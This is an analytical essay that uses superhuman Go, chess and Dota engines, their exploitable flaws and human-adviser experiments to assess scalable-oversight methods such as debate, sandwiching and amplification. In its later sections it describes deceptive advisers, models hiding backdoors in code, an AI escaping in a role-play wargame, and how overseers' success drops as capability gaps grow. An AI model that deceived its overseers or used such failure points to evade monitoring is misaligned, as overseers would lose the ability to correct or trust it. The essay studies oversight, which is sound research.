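The 91 per cent came from the new "gift" attack, in which KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones and then needs to take one back. The rules forbid this because it would repeat an earlier position. Wu says in the comments on *Beyond the Board* that the network's output in these positions is the same whichever version of the repetition rule is in force, probably because the rule almost never matters. More search fixes this error fairly easily, since the trap is only two or three moves deep.

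All the other attacks in the table used rings. According to Wu, a huge number of ring positions are possible, because the size of the ring, the state of the group inside it and the liberties on each side can all vary. People can handle most of these with the same basic idea, but the network seems to learn them almost case by case.

The vision transformer's losses are evidence against the view that passing information between neighbours is the whole cause, although it was a weaker engine that reached top human level only with about 32,768 visits. Tseng and colleagues suspect the training method instead. An engine that only plays against itself never meets an opponent that builds rings on purpose.

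The repairs did make attacks harder. The attacker that won 81 per cent of its games against the nine-round version at 512 visits won only 4 per cent at 4,096 visits. The 42 per cent at 65,536 visits came from a different attacker. In the nine-round training, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them, so a faster way to find them might eventually make KataGo safe.

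### Go engines in 2026

No published test seems to show whether the latest Go engines still have these flaws. In August 2026 Ke Jie, who lost 3–0 to AlphaGo in 2017, said in a livestream that people can now beat the best programs by "playing dumb", according to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026). He said that playing confusing moves makes the program gradually collapse, and that this can work even when the program starts with nine extra stones. Ke called this exploiting a bug rather than winning by real strength, and said he would certainly have beaten AlphaGo if he had known about it. His description resembles the ring attack, but 凤凰网 doesn't specify which engines or versions he meant, so it is weak evidence about current engines.

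Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 in ordinary play the previous month after losing the first game, as 강 (2026) reports in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*. According to *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), in the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报, Shin had a two-stone head start, worth about 17 points, and five hours a game, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move. In the second game he chose an opening that settled much of the board early, then protected his lead. Shin needed two extra stones and far more time to win this way, whereas Pelrine could give a KataGo bot from several years earlier nine stones and still win with the ring attack.

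### Thousands of teams against OpenAI Five

The best test of whether a crowd can find an engine's flaws by itself comes from the video game Dota 2, in which two teams of five fight to destroy a building in each other's base. OpenAI Five, a program that learned mainly by playing against itself, beat the world champions 2–0 in April 2019, in a version of the game limited to 17 of its 117 characters. OpenAI then let the public play against it for a little over three days to find out whether it was "exploitable or can otherwise be reliably beaten" (OpenAI, 2019). Irpan (2019) fully expected somebody to find a simple trick it couldn't handle.

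*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that 3,193 teams played 7,257 competitive games against the program and won 42 of them, or 0.6 per cent. That slightly understates how well people did, because they abandoned 3,140 of the games counted as losses. They won 1 per cent of the games they played to the end.

Twenty-nine teams won at least once, but few won again. One team won ten games, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019). The other 28 teams won 32 games between them, so at most four of them won more than once.

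The ten wins came in a row, which was almost certainly not luck. Even a team that usually won half its games would win ten in a row only about once in a thousand tries. ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2* describes the team's method. The players avoided big fights and attacked buildings in different parts of the map. They used invisibility, which the program handled badly, to escape and strike again. They also bought equipment for destroying buildings quickly, because the program was slow to defend its base. The same plan kept working because the program did not learn during the event, according to WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena*.

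Players shared the weaknesses they found on Reddit and Discord, but this apparently didn't help many other teams win repeatedly. Exploiting the weaknesses may have required too much skill. The people who beat the program were mostly very strong players, and a professional team from Thailand got the first win, after 459 games. In GamesBeat's *OpenAI's Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches*, Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, concluded that nobody had found an easy exploit and that this was a reason to be more confident in future systems.

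That conclusion now looks too optimistic. Three days is a short test, given that KataGo's flaw went unexploited for about three years of public use. Three days before the event, OpenAI had announced that it was retiring the program from competition, and nobody seems to have trained a program to attack it as Wang and colleagues did against KataGo. The event shows that a crowd can find a repeatable way to beat a very strong program within days, but that most teams may still be unable to use it.

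### Fortresses and other chess errors

Fortresses are the best-known chess positions that engines misjudge. The defender has less material but arranges the pieces so that the attacker can never break through. An engine may keep evaluating the position as winning because the attacker has more material and the search finds no forced draw. Searching further doesn't necessarily help, because the attacker can shuffle pieces for a long time without making progress.

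*Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a game in which the engine Leela, using a transformer network, built a fortress in a lost position and drew against Stockfish. After searching 11 billion positions, Stockfish still evaluated itself as seven pawns ahead, and its evaluation stayed above three pawns for more than 100 moves. A larger version of Leela's network gave the only drawing move a probability of 92.8 per cent and rated a draw as by far the most likely result.

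Some newer networks can therefore recognize at least some fortresses. Stockfish 19 may have improved too, since its network learned from evaluations by one of Leela's networks. However, a single well-chosen example can't show how common the remaining errors are. *Diversifying AI* (2023), a study of AlphaZero, collects other positions that are hard for engines. In one, Black has many ways to delay checkmate, and most engines struggle to calculate them all, although a person can see that none of them prevents it.

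These errors are less useful to a human opponent than KataGo's ring problem, because an engine that misjudges a fortress usually draws rather than loses. A draw would still be an excellent result for an unaided player, and anyone who could force the same fortress in every game would draw every time. But the player has to reach the fortress without losing to the engine's tactics, and nobody seems to have found a reliable way to do this against a modern engine.

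Chess programmers disagree about whether such a method exists. *Can Humans Evolve to Beat the Engines* (towforce, 2025) argues that the Go attack makes it plausible, since a middling player learned to beat a program stronger than AlphaGo. Another participant replies that chess is different because Stockfish, though imperfect, is good enough to hold the draw. That is a good reason to doubt that people will *win* regularly, since correspondence players with engines rarely beat each other. The argument is weaker for strange positions that neither side would normally choose, because KataGo looked just as safe until somebody trained a program to attack it.

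### Whether these wins count

Pelrine won by exploiting a bug with a strategy that a program had discovered, but still had to apply a general idea to new positions in every game. The program itself loses to novices. One participant in *Go has been un-solved* objects that people are only carrying out a plan that took a huge amount of computing to find. The original poster replies that players always prepare with books, friends and computers, and that nobody would credit the computer if someone used it to find a flaw in Carlsen's favourite opening and then beat him.

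Both have a point, but they are answering different questions. The wins don't show that people understand Go as well as KataGo does. Pelrine would presumably still lose nearly every game outside the positions with rings, so in that sense finding flaws doesn't close the gap in skill.

But someone deciding whether to trust an engine's judgement needs to know where it fails, so a reliable bug matters more to them than who would win a normal game. When KataGo puts its winning chances at 99 per cent and there is a large ring of stones on the board, even a weak player who knows about the bug has good reason to doubt the number.

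## Judging moves one could not have found

Most engine mistakes come without a warning sign like KataGo's rings, so a person deciding whether to trust a move usually has to judge the move itself. Someone weaker than the engine can do this well only if judging a move takes less skill than finding it.

### A forced mate and a quiet move

Suppose an engine announces checkmate in three moves, beginning with a queen sacrifice. With 30 legal moves in each position, there are 30^5, or about 24 million, ways to play the next five half-moves, and a player looking for the mate has to find it among them. But if every white move gives check and leaves Black only two legal replies, checking the engine's solution means going through just four lines. A club player can do that in a few minutes without trusting the engine at all, because the rules define checkmate. (Nobody really searches 24 million lines,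 since players look at checks first. But many would never consider giving up the queen.)

A quiet positional move is much harder to verify. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) includes a position in which most players would capture on h5 with a rook. AlphaZero instead moves its queen to c1, to regroup on the other side of the board. The line that justifies this move runs for eight white moves without a check, so Black has many possible replies at every turn. Even then, the verdict is only that White is better. A club player who plays through the line learns how AlphaZero predicts the game will go, but not whether Black could do better or whether the final position is really good for White.

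*Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025) concludes that the move sequences behind engine evaluations are often too hard for most players to follow. Even a correct evaluation may be of little use to them, because a strong move can become weak if the player doesn't find the follow-up.

### How a dispute shortens the check

Debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems in which two systems argue opposite sides before a weaker judge. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced the method, which is easiest to understand through board games.

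Suppose a judge has to check an engine's claim that a move for White wins at least a rook within ten half-moves. With 30 moves per position, there are 30^10, or about 6 × 10^14, possible lines. Even if the engine wrote down its answer to every possible reply, the judge would have to check 30^5, or about 24 million, lines, because Black has five moves to choose. If a second engine plays Black against the first, the judge only has to follow one line of ten half-moves and count the pieces at the end. The first engine can win the rook whatever Black does if the claim is true; otherwise, the second engine can prevent it.

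Irving and colleagues give a similar example from Go. Nobody much weaker than AlphaZero can tell whether its move is best. But a second copy of AlphaZero can reply to the move, the first can reply to that, and so on until the game ends, when even a novice can count the score.

The same trick works outside games. Suppose Alice says how many prime numbers there are below a million, and Bob thinks she is lying. Alice must also say how many of them are in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob points to that half. They repeat this on the half he chose, and after about 20 rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge then checks whether that number is prime.

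### The theorem and its assumptions

Irving and colleagues prove a general result about a class of problems called PSPACE. A computer can solve these problems using memory that grows as a fixed power of the problem's size, rather than doubling with every small addition, though it may need an enormous amount of time. Perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns is one such problem.

For every problem in this class, there is a judge that needs only a reasonable amount of time, and a debate of reasonable length, such that optimal play by both sides leads to the right answer. In symbols, the answer to a question q is yes exactly when

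∃x₁ ∀x₂ ∃x₃ … H(q, x₁, x₂, x₃, …) = 1,

where H is the judge. In words, Alice has a first statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she has an answer, and so on until the judge accepts. Without a debate, the same kind of judge could confirm only answers that come with a short proof, such as a forced mate with few replies.

The theorem assumes that both sides play optimally and that the judge reads the final position correctly. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and say that debate in practice depends on whether it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie", a question they leave to experiments.

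Engines don't play optimally, and two copies of the same engine share their mistakes. If two copies of KataGo argued over a position with a large ring of stones, both might overlook the danger, and the judge would see a convincing game with the wrong result. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) gives protocols in which the side arguing for the correct answer has the better expected result even when its computing time is limited. These protocols guarantee that a good honest strategy exists, but an engine may not have learned it.

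The judge's errors matter even if they are rare in ordinary games, because a dishonest debater can aim every time for the positions that cause them, as Pelrine aimed for rings. For example, a judge who counts pieces might not notice that the side with an extra rook is about to lose that rook.

Playing the game to the end removes this problem, since the judge then needs only the rules. But the result can only be a win, a draw or a loss. If the quiet queen move and the rook capture both lead to a draw with perfect play, a perfect debate can't distinguish them, even if one is much harder for the opponent to defend against.

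Chess is also an unusually favourable case. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) points out that a game between two opponents is already a debate about who wins, but that few other problems naturally take this form.

### Advisers who may be lying

Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2020), in *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety*, proposed an experiment in which a chess player gets advice from an AI system much stronger than either player. The system is either friendly or trying to make the player lose, and the player doesn't know which. The player does know the chance of each, and a hostile adviser is likely enough that always following the advice would be worse than always ignoring it. The player could choose a move before hearing the advice, then keep it or switch to one the adviser suggests, which would show whether the advice matters.

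Miller and colleagues would train the advisers with an AI player first and bring in people later. They would then look for the probability of friendliness below which the player ignores an adviser. Ignoring an adviser with a 40 per cent chance of being friendly would be a worse sign than ignoring only those below 20 per cent. They also expected that friendly advisers might have to recommend moves that look good instead of the best ones, because the best move can look strange to a person and a hostile adviser can say anything a friendly one can.

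In late 2023, an organizer posting as Zane tried a version with people as advisers. *Deception Chess* describes the first game, in which a player called Alex faced the program Komodo 12. Alex had three advisers and knew that two of them were lying to make Alex lose, but not which two. On the US rating scale, Alex was very roughly 800 to 900 and the advisers 1500 to 1600. Zane, who was also the honest adviser, estimated the program's rating at 1200 to 1300. Alex would normally have had little chance against it, but won.

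Alex found judging suggested moves much easier than thinking of them, and recognized good moves that would not otherwise have come to mind. But Alex was much worse at judging the advisers, and ended the game 70 per cent confident that one of the liars was the honest adviser. On move 21, Zane recommended a queen move that was a mistake. The liar whom Alex trusted thought the move was good, so he argued against it by making up a danger that the queen might get trapped. The queen really could have been trapped, so the lie may have saved the game. On move 30, Zane recommended a pawn push that led to a simple winning endgame. Everyone distrusted it because it looked like a sacrifice, which is the problem Miller and colleagues expected friendly advisers to have.

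One win is weak evidence, especially since the liars spent much of the game giving good advice to gain trust, and the program blundered before they could use that trust.

In the second game, a beginner lost with advisers rated about 1900 on Chess.com. On move 22, short of time, the beginner captured a rook because a dishonest adviser suggested it, even though the honest adviser called it a horrible blunder. The beginner said afterwards that the dishonest adviser was certainly lying, which may have been hindsight. With such a weak player, the advisers could rarely discuss more than a move or two ahead. They argued from general principles instead, and the honest adviser found it harder to justify his suggestions that way.

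Zane organized only these two games. Their rules also barred advisers from settling an argument by playing the position out, since people usually can't try out a real-world plan before choosing it. This restriction makes the test more realistic, but it removes the method that lets a novice judge a dispute in Go.

In *AI debate* (2023), Richard Willis wrote both sides of two disputes, as an honest and a dishonest "AI", and asked readers to choose between them. In the first position, three of the five readers who answered preferred the weaker move, including the strongest player, who had a US rating of 2100. This was a hard test because the two moves were close in strength. One reader who chose the better move did so mainly because it looked less human.

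In the second position, one reader questioned both sides at length and then chose the dishonest side's move with 75 per cent confidence. That move turned an advantage of about two pawns into a deficit of about two. The liar had shown a line in which Black's best reply seemed to lose material, and the reader never asked the honest side about it. Even with Stockfish's answer, the reader couldn't see why Black was winning six moves later. Willis's rules may have contributed to the mistake, because each side answered only the reader's questions and couldn't respond to the other. In a proper debate, the honest side would have attacked the false line without waiting for a question.

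Newer experiments replace the human players with AI systems. Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026) found in *Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters* that four AI agents choosing chess moves together did better than one alone, but that with a single deceptive member the group did worse than a lone agent.

A little good advice can help a player a lot if the player follows it. *On the Effect of Cheating in Chess* (2026) studies games in which White takes some moves from an engine against an equally strong opponent. One well-chosen engine move raises White's average score from 0.51 to 0.67, and four raise it to 0.91. By the Elo formula, these gains are equivalent to about 115 and 395 rating points. But a cheater knows that the engine's advice is meant to help, whereas a player who has to work out which advisers to believe may reject the one suggestion that matters.

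### Teaching an engine's ideas to grandmasters

People could learn the ideas behind an engine's moves instead of judging one move at a time. Schut and colleagues looked for patterns in AlphaZero's network that accompanied its plans. They kept those that contained something missing from human games and that another program could learn from examples. They turned these patterns, which they call concepts, into puzzles for four grandmasters. Three were rated between 2700 and 2800, and the fourth between 2600 and 2700.

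Each grandmaster first tried to solve a set of puzzles alone, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The percentages are from Schut and colleagues, and the puzzle counts are derived from their study design.

| Grandmaster | Before | After | Puzzles solved |
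|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 0, then 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 4, then 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 3, then 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 6, then 7 of 16 |

Together the grandmasters went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. Chance alone would produce a difference this large about 4 per cent of the time if the answers were independent, but they aren't, because each grandmaster gave many of them and several puzzles shared a concept. The study had no control group, so practice or slightly easier puzzles in the last round could explain part of the gain. It also didn't test whether the grandmasters remembered the concepts later or won more games.

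Their comments are better evidence that they could judge moves they hadn't found. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to e3. AlphaZero first put it on g5, so that Black would attack it by moving a pawn to h6, and then retreated to e3. The pawn on h6 weakens Black's king, and a queen sacrifice a few moves later works only because of that weakness. After seeing the lines, the grandmaster called the idea clever and explained what was wrong with the pawn on h6.

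The grandmasters also found some moves that they judged differently from AlphaZero. In the last round, they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose another one. Schut and colleagues suspect that the grandmasters fell back on familiar strategies. They may also sometimes have been right to disagree, since the scoring counted only AlphaZero's choice as correct.

In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) used a superhuman program to estimate the quality of more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021, generating 58 billion game patterns that could have arisen but didn't. They found that superhuman programs may have improved human decisions after AlphaGo appeared, and that the improvement coincided with an increase in moves nobody had played before.

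This suggests that strong players can learn from engines over several years without verbal explanations. But the study can't rule out other causes, because it had no comparable group of professionals without engines. Some of the improvement could come from memorizing engine moves, which would not help a player judge unfamiliar moves.

### Explanations that people can check

Viswanathan Anand recently said that people can still disagree with an engine but have "lost the ability to explain why". Cui, Ling and Ng (2026) quote him in *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language* and test whether explanations of an engine's analysis help people. They gave 30 university students 30 puzzles from a children's book on tactics. The students solved puzzles without help, with the book's solution, or with a description a language model wrote from Stockfish's analysis.

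The score was Stockfish's estimate of the winning chances in the final position. In one version of the test, the opponent always played the engine's top-ranked reply. In the other, it played whichever of three strong replies the student handled worst.

| Help | Preferred replies | Worst of three replies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.452 | 0.437 |
| Book's solution | 0.573 | 0.531 |
| AI-written description | 0.604 | 0.513 |
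| Engine playing for the student | 0.722 | 0.722 |

The AI-written descriptions closed 56 per cent of the gap to the engine when the opponent made the preferred replies, but only 27 per cent when the opponent could deviate. The book's solutions closed 45 and 33 per cent respectively. With 30 students, the difference between the two kinds of text could be due to chance, but both helped less when the opponent could deviate. The students had apparently learned the sequence of moves more than the reasons for it. All the descriptions were honest, so the experiment did not test whether students could detect bad advice.

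Two experiments outside chess did include bad advice. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), people solved mazes with an AI system that was sometimes wrong. On hard mazes, they followed its wrong answers less often when it also highlighted its path. But in *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), people followed wrong recommendations more often when the system showed predicted outcomes as an explanation (70.9 per cent of the time) than when it gave no explanation (62.0 per cent).

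The difference probably arises because people can check a highlighted path by following it with their eyes, but have to take a prediction on trust. An engine's main line can be either kind of help. For a forced mate, players can check the line as they would the path through the maze, because a false claim fails as soon as somebody tries it. For a quiet move, the line is mostly a prediction and may only make the player more confident.

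*Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy* (2024) reports, however, that even novices at the board game Diplomacy were fairly cautious about an AI's advice. It also cites research from other fields, where explanations improved decisions in some studies and led people to accept wrong answers in others.

AI systems now explain chess moves fluently. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) presents a small language model that plays at about the level of a typical grandmaster. For each position, the model gives a move, the line it expects and its reasoning in prose, including what is wrong with the alternatives. The paper evaluates the explanations by the strength of the moves, performance on tactical puzzles and other language models' ratings of the prose. None of these tests measures whether the explanations help readers tell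 good moves from bad ones more reliably. A coherent argument for a bad move could also get a high rating for its prose.

### More time and more judges

None of the advice experiments varied how much time people had to consider the same advice, so the evidence on time is anecdotal. Lack of time clearly contributed to the beginner's loss in *Deception Chess*. Willis's overconfident reader first thought that more time would raise the chance of choosing correctly to about 85 per cent. After seeing the engine's analysis, the reader doubted that any realistic amount of questioning would have exposed the mistake.

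A rough calculation shows why time helps with some moves and not others. Suppose a player can check one line a minute. The four lines of the forced mate take four minutes. A quiet plan with three plausible replies at each of five turns has 3^5, or 243, lines, which take about four hours. A ten-turn plan has 59,049 lines, which take about 123 eight-hour days. Even then, the player has to judge the final positions correctly.

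Twenty people sharing that work could check the 243 lines in about twelve minutes, provided that each can recognize a bad position at the end of a line. But if everyone hears the same arguments before voting, shared errors limit the gain from adding people. In *DeliChess*, groups often preferred another move even when a member had already chosen the best one.

Groups can also fall for the same dishonest adviser as individuals. *Strategic disinformation outperforms honesty in competition for social influence* (Kurvers, Hertz and colleagues, 2021) tested an honest adviser against one who strategically gave false information when people were ignoring him. The strategic adviser won more influence over individuals, over pairs who could communicate and over groups that decided by majority. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues,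 2026) reports a better result outside board games, from several human judges who voted after reading a debate. No chess experiment has combined a real debate, in which each side can refute the other, with a group of weaker players as judges.

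## What the record implies for overseeing AI systems

A chess player who has to accept or reject an engine's advice is an overseer, a person or group that must judge whether an AI system's output is good. So are people who ask AI systems for computer code, medical advice or business plans. They use a system because it is better than they are at the task, which also makes its mistakes harder for them to notice. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for methods of judging systems that are more capable than their overseers. Several of these methods rely on extra human time or extra people, so the record of games is some evidence about whether they can work.

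Deferring to a much stronger chess program is sound in almost every position, but someone who always defers to a system will also accept its obvious errors. A commenter on AI Impacts' article about group performance suggests that even a grandmaster with hours to think should assume that such a chess program won't make "any mistake that you can understand as a mistake", and should conclude that a strange move is good. However, *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) describes a simple strategy that consistently beats superhuman Go programs, which lose to it through errors that a novice could see.

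### Cotra's proposal and the sandwich test

In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposed that researchers practise on AI systems that already were, or could be, superhuman in a narrow area. Cotra's example was OpenAI's language model GPT-3, which had processed so much medical text that it could probably give better health advice than strangers on the internet. But it was trained to continue a piece of writing, so it might just imitate one of those strangers. The problem was how people who knew less about illness than GPT-3 could get its best advice and know that they had.

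Cotra deliberately left game engines out. AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned only by playing itself, probably makes moves that top players couldn't reliably recognize as good. But nobody has to recognize them, because the rules determine who won and the program can train on the result. Cotra wanted tasks with no such result to train on, like giving advice or writing a story.

The proposed test, which Cotra called sandwiching, puts an AI system between people who are worse at a task and people who are better. The first group supervises the system, using whatever help the researchers want to test. The experts then score the result. For example, people who can't program might supervise a coding model, and software engineers would check whether its programs were any good. One way to express the outcome is

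share of the gap closed = (non-experts with help − non-experts alone) / (experts − non-experts alone).

If non-experts score 40 alone and 60 with help, and experts score 80, the help closes half the gap. The chess students in Cui and colleagues' experiment took a similar test, with Stockfish in place of the experts.

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, describes an early experiment of this kind. People answered two sets of hard questions by talking to an unreliable language model. The participants did better than they had without help and better than the model alone, according to *A Comparative Analysis on Ethical Benchmarking in Large Language Models* (2024).

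Early chess centaurs, teams of a person and an engine, played better than either could alone, but by 2017 their advantage had become too small to detect. Combining a person with a machine works best when each contributes something the other lacks. A good result from people working with a 2022 language model is therefore weak evidence about models that are much further ahead of their users.

*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies sandwiching to "vibe coding", in which users describe the software they want in ordinary language and an AI system builds it. The experiment was designed to avoid judging complete programs, because this takes a lot of expert time and ordinary bugs can make it hard to tell whether the system understood the user, which is the more important question. Unlike chess players, whose goal is to win, these users also can't fully say what they want.

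Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, commented on a draft of Cotra's proposal. He saw some value in sandwiching because people who are hard to fool could check whether a system had fooled people who are easier to fool. But he warned that a method might pass this test only because the system couldn't yet model human psychology in detail. Once a system is better than every expert, no one can run the test in most fields, because they have no equivalent of the stronger engine that can take the experts' place in chess.

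### Building a better judge out of many limited ones

Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of debate, also proposed amplification, which splits a hard question into parts that many people or AI assistants can answer. In his essay *capability amplification*, someone asks an AI system whether table salt or table sugar dissolves better in water, and the system can't answer. The person then asks how to measure solubility, and then how much of each substance dissolves in a litre of water. The answers are 360 grams of salt and 2 kilograms of sugar, so sugar is nearly six times as soluble. Together, the person and the system have answered a question that the system couldn't answer alone.

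Each assistant can also pass parts of its question to further assistants, which produces a tree. The next step is to train a new AI system to give the tree's answers directly. That system becomes the assistant in the next round, and the process repeats.

According to *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, the new system should be stronger than the old one but weaker than the whole tree of old ones that checks its work. If this works, the overseer always stays stronger than the system it oversees, and a gap like the one in chess never opens. Thorough checks take a lot of resources, so the tree would make them rarely and at random, with a severe penalty for anything subversive.

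Christiano took AlphaGo Zero as a proof of concept. As *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* explains, the program has learned to guess which move it will choose and who will win. Before each move, it uses these guesses to guide 1,600 steps of search, and usually finds a better move than its first guess. Training then teaches it to guess what the search would have chosen. The next search starts from better guesses, so it finds better moves, and the guesses improve again.

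### Could a tree of people play superhuman Go?

A large enough group with unlimited time could match a superhuman game engine in a trivial sense, by doing its calculations by hand. Each person could do a few of the multiplications in AlphaGo Zero's network and pass the results on, and the group would eventually produce a superhuman move. But none of them would know why the move was good, or notice if somebody had replaced the network with one designed to lose, so they would be useless as overseers.

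In a more interesting tree, each person would judge one position as a Go player. Suppose 1,600 equally strong players did this and a perfect organizer combined their judgements. Together they would have 1,600 times the thinking time of one player, or 10.6 doublings. If each doubling added 50 to 100 rating points, the range assumed earlier for chess, the tree would play 530 to 1,060 points better than any one of its members.

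That could be enough to overtake an engine 800 points ahead, but several things would reduce the gain. Each doubling of thinking time probably adds less than the one before. If all 1,600 players mistake a weak group of stones for a safe one, the tree's evaluation will contain the same mistake. People also learn slowly from what a search finds. AlphaGo Zero repeated its cycle of searching and learning many times, while the grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's ideas still missed more than half of the new puzzles.

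Games also give a search a definite final result, which most questions don't have. Charlie Steiner, commenting on *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, points out that someone wins a simulated game of Go even if both sides play badly. This stops the program's guesses from drifting away from reality. A tree of people discussing economic policy has no such result. Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero was in this sense better grounded than amplification in general.

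### Yudkowsky's objection

In a 2018 exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky argued that many ordinary thinkers don't add up to one exceptional thinker. He imagined copies of a bright person who knows only arithmetic, each working for one day, long enough to learn algebra, and then stopping for good. He doubted that any number of them could invent an advanced method of training neural networks that depends on calculus. They could follow instructions for running a smarter program, but their good intentions wouldn't affect what it did. He wasn't sure that people with an IQ of 90 who each lived for one day would ever invent the wheel.

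Christiano had already described much the same difficulty in *capability amplification*. In his example, people who have never seen calculus get one day each to contribute to a good textbook on general relativity. Perhaps none of them could understand the theory in a day, so the understanding would have to be spread across many people, who would still need to write correct sentences about it. He wrote that this "sounds like a hard problem".

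Christiano replied to Yudkowsky that even people who each have little time would eventually converge on good enough answers to the questions we face. He agreed that amplification can't do better than letting one person think for as long as they like, but didn't see this as a strong objection. He thought their real disagreement was about how far people can divide up thinking, and he wanted to find simple tasks on which they expected different results and run the experiment.

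Yudkowsky also objected that a group of well-meaning people can run a harmful process that none of them understands. Christiano agreed, and said his argument didn't depend on good parts always making a good whole. He hoped to start with weak assistants that weren't pursuing anything harmful, and to combine them in ways that didn't introduce harmful aims. Yudkowsky accepted that a civilization of long-lived Christianos could do good things. So the dispute is largely about how much one person has to understand, and for how long.

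### What the games say about the dispute

The results from group play mostly support Yudkowsky's view. Thousands of people voting on moves played about as well as one ordinary grandmaster, a team of five Go professionals lost to AlphaGo, and the groups in *DeliChess* often did not choose a member's correct move. None of these groups was clearly much stronger than its best member.

Irina Krush's analysis tree from the World's game against Kasparov is the best evidence for Christiano's view. But Krush followed the whole game for four months, with regular help from a grandmaster. Her tree shows that people can divide up the calculation when someone understands the whole position, and none of Yudkowsky's one-day workers does.

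Some chess knowledge could be passed intact from one person to the next. The two rules of thumb that would have saved Hydra in its second loss to Arno Nickel fit in a sentence, and a newcomer could follow them the next day. But a feel for which locked positions offer winning chances takes years to develop, and nobody seems able to write it down in full. Amplification should work much better for knowledge that can be written down.

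None of these games had the structure that Christiano proposed, so they can't settle the question. A direct test in chess would be cheap. A hundred club players could each spend ten minutes on part of a position, seeing only the notes that earlier players had left. The experimenters could compare the team's moves with those of a master and of one club player who had the same total time. If the team did about as well as the lone player, dividing the work would have weakened its play very little.

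Christiano also doubts that judging arguments is easier than solving problems. If a team could reliably tell good arguments from bad ones, its members could build a solution by proposing steps and keeping the good ones. This reasoning makes sense for large teams with plenty of time. It applies less to a club player with five minutes, who can check a forced mate but might never have found it.

### Oversight success and the rating gap

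In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured oversight with Elo ratings, which are also used to rate chess players. They had language models play four games in which an overseer tries to stop or expose an opponent, and gave each model one rating as an overseer and another as an opponent. They compared these ratings with the model's general ability, as measured by Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers.

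The researchers assumed that skill in each role stays flat below some minimum level of general ability, then rises in a straight line, and finally levels off. For example, being slightly cleverer doesn't help a person who barely knows the rules of chess, and two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw. The researchers used the fitted lines to estimate how often an overseer would succeed against a system 400 points ahead in general ability.

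| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right side after three rounds of argument | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Help four other villagers identify a secret killer | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a fault hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping in a role-play | 9.4% |

Debate scores far higher than the other games, but a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time. The debates therefore gave the judge almost no help at this gap. In the other three games, a player making random choices would almost never win.

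The trends in debate were more encouraging. On one set of questions, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. On another, ability made little difference to either role. In the code game, extra ability helped the attackers more than the overseers, but only because more capable attackers produced a working backdoor more often; they were no better at hiding it.

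These estimates are for language models told to play a part, and 400 points on Chatbot Arena do not equal 400 points in chess. People may also make better judges. Carro and colleagues found that debate led people to correct their judgements, but not weaker AI models.

Engels and colleagues also considered closing a large gap in small steps. A trusted system oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Every step has to succeed, so

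overall chance of success = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ.

In one of their examples, the final system is 500 points ahead of the first overseer in general ability and 300 points ahead in the oversight game. The overseer has about a 15 per cent chance of success in a single step. With two steps, each has a 43 per cent chance of success, so the chance that both succeed is 18 per cent. With three steps, the overall chance falls to 16 per cent, because the added chance of failure outweighs the benefit of smaller gaps.

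The chain helped so little because the first overseer would be only 200 points ahead of an opponent of equal general ability. Suppose instead that it would be 700 points ahead of an equal, and that the final system leads by 1,000 points in general ability but still by 300 in the game. A single step again succeeds 15 per cent of the time, but a chain of six succeeds 76 per cent of the time. Small steps are therefore most useful when overseeing an equal is already much easier than deceiving one. (The estimates in the table already assume the best number of steps.)

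### Weak teachers and strong students

Overseers also affect what a system learns, because developers often train it on their judgements. In 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested this by having a small language model label examples, mistakes included, and training a larger model on the labels. They measured

share of the gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (student trained on correct answers − teacher).

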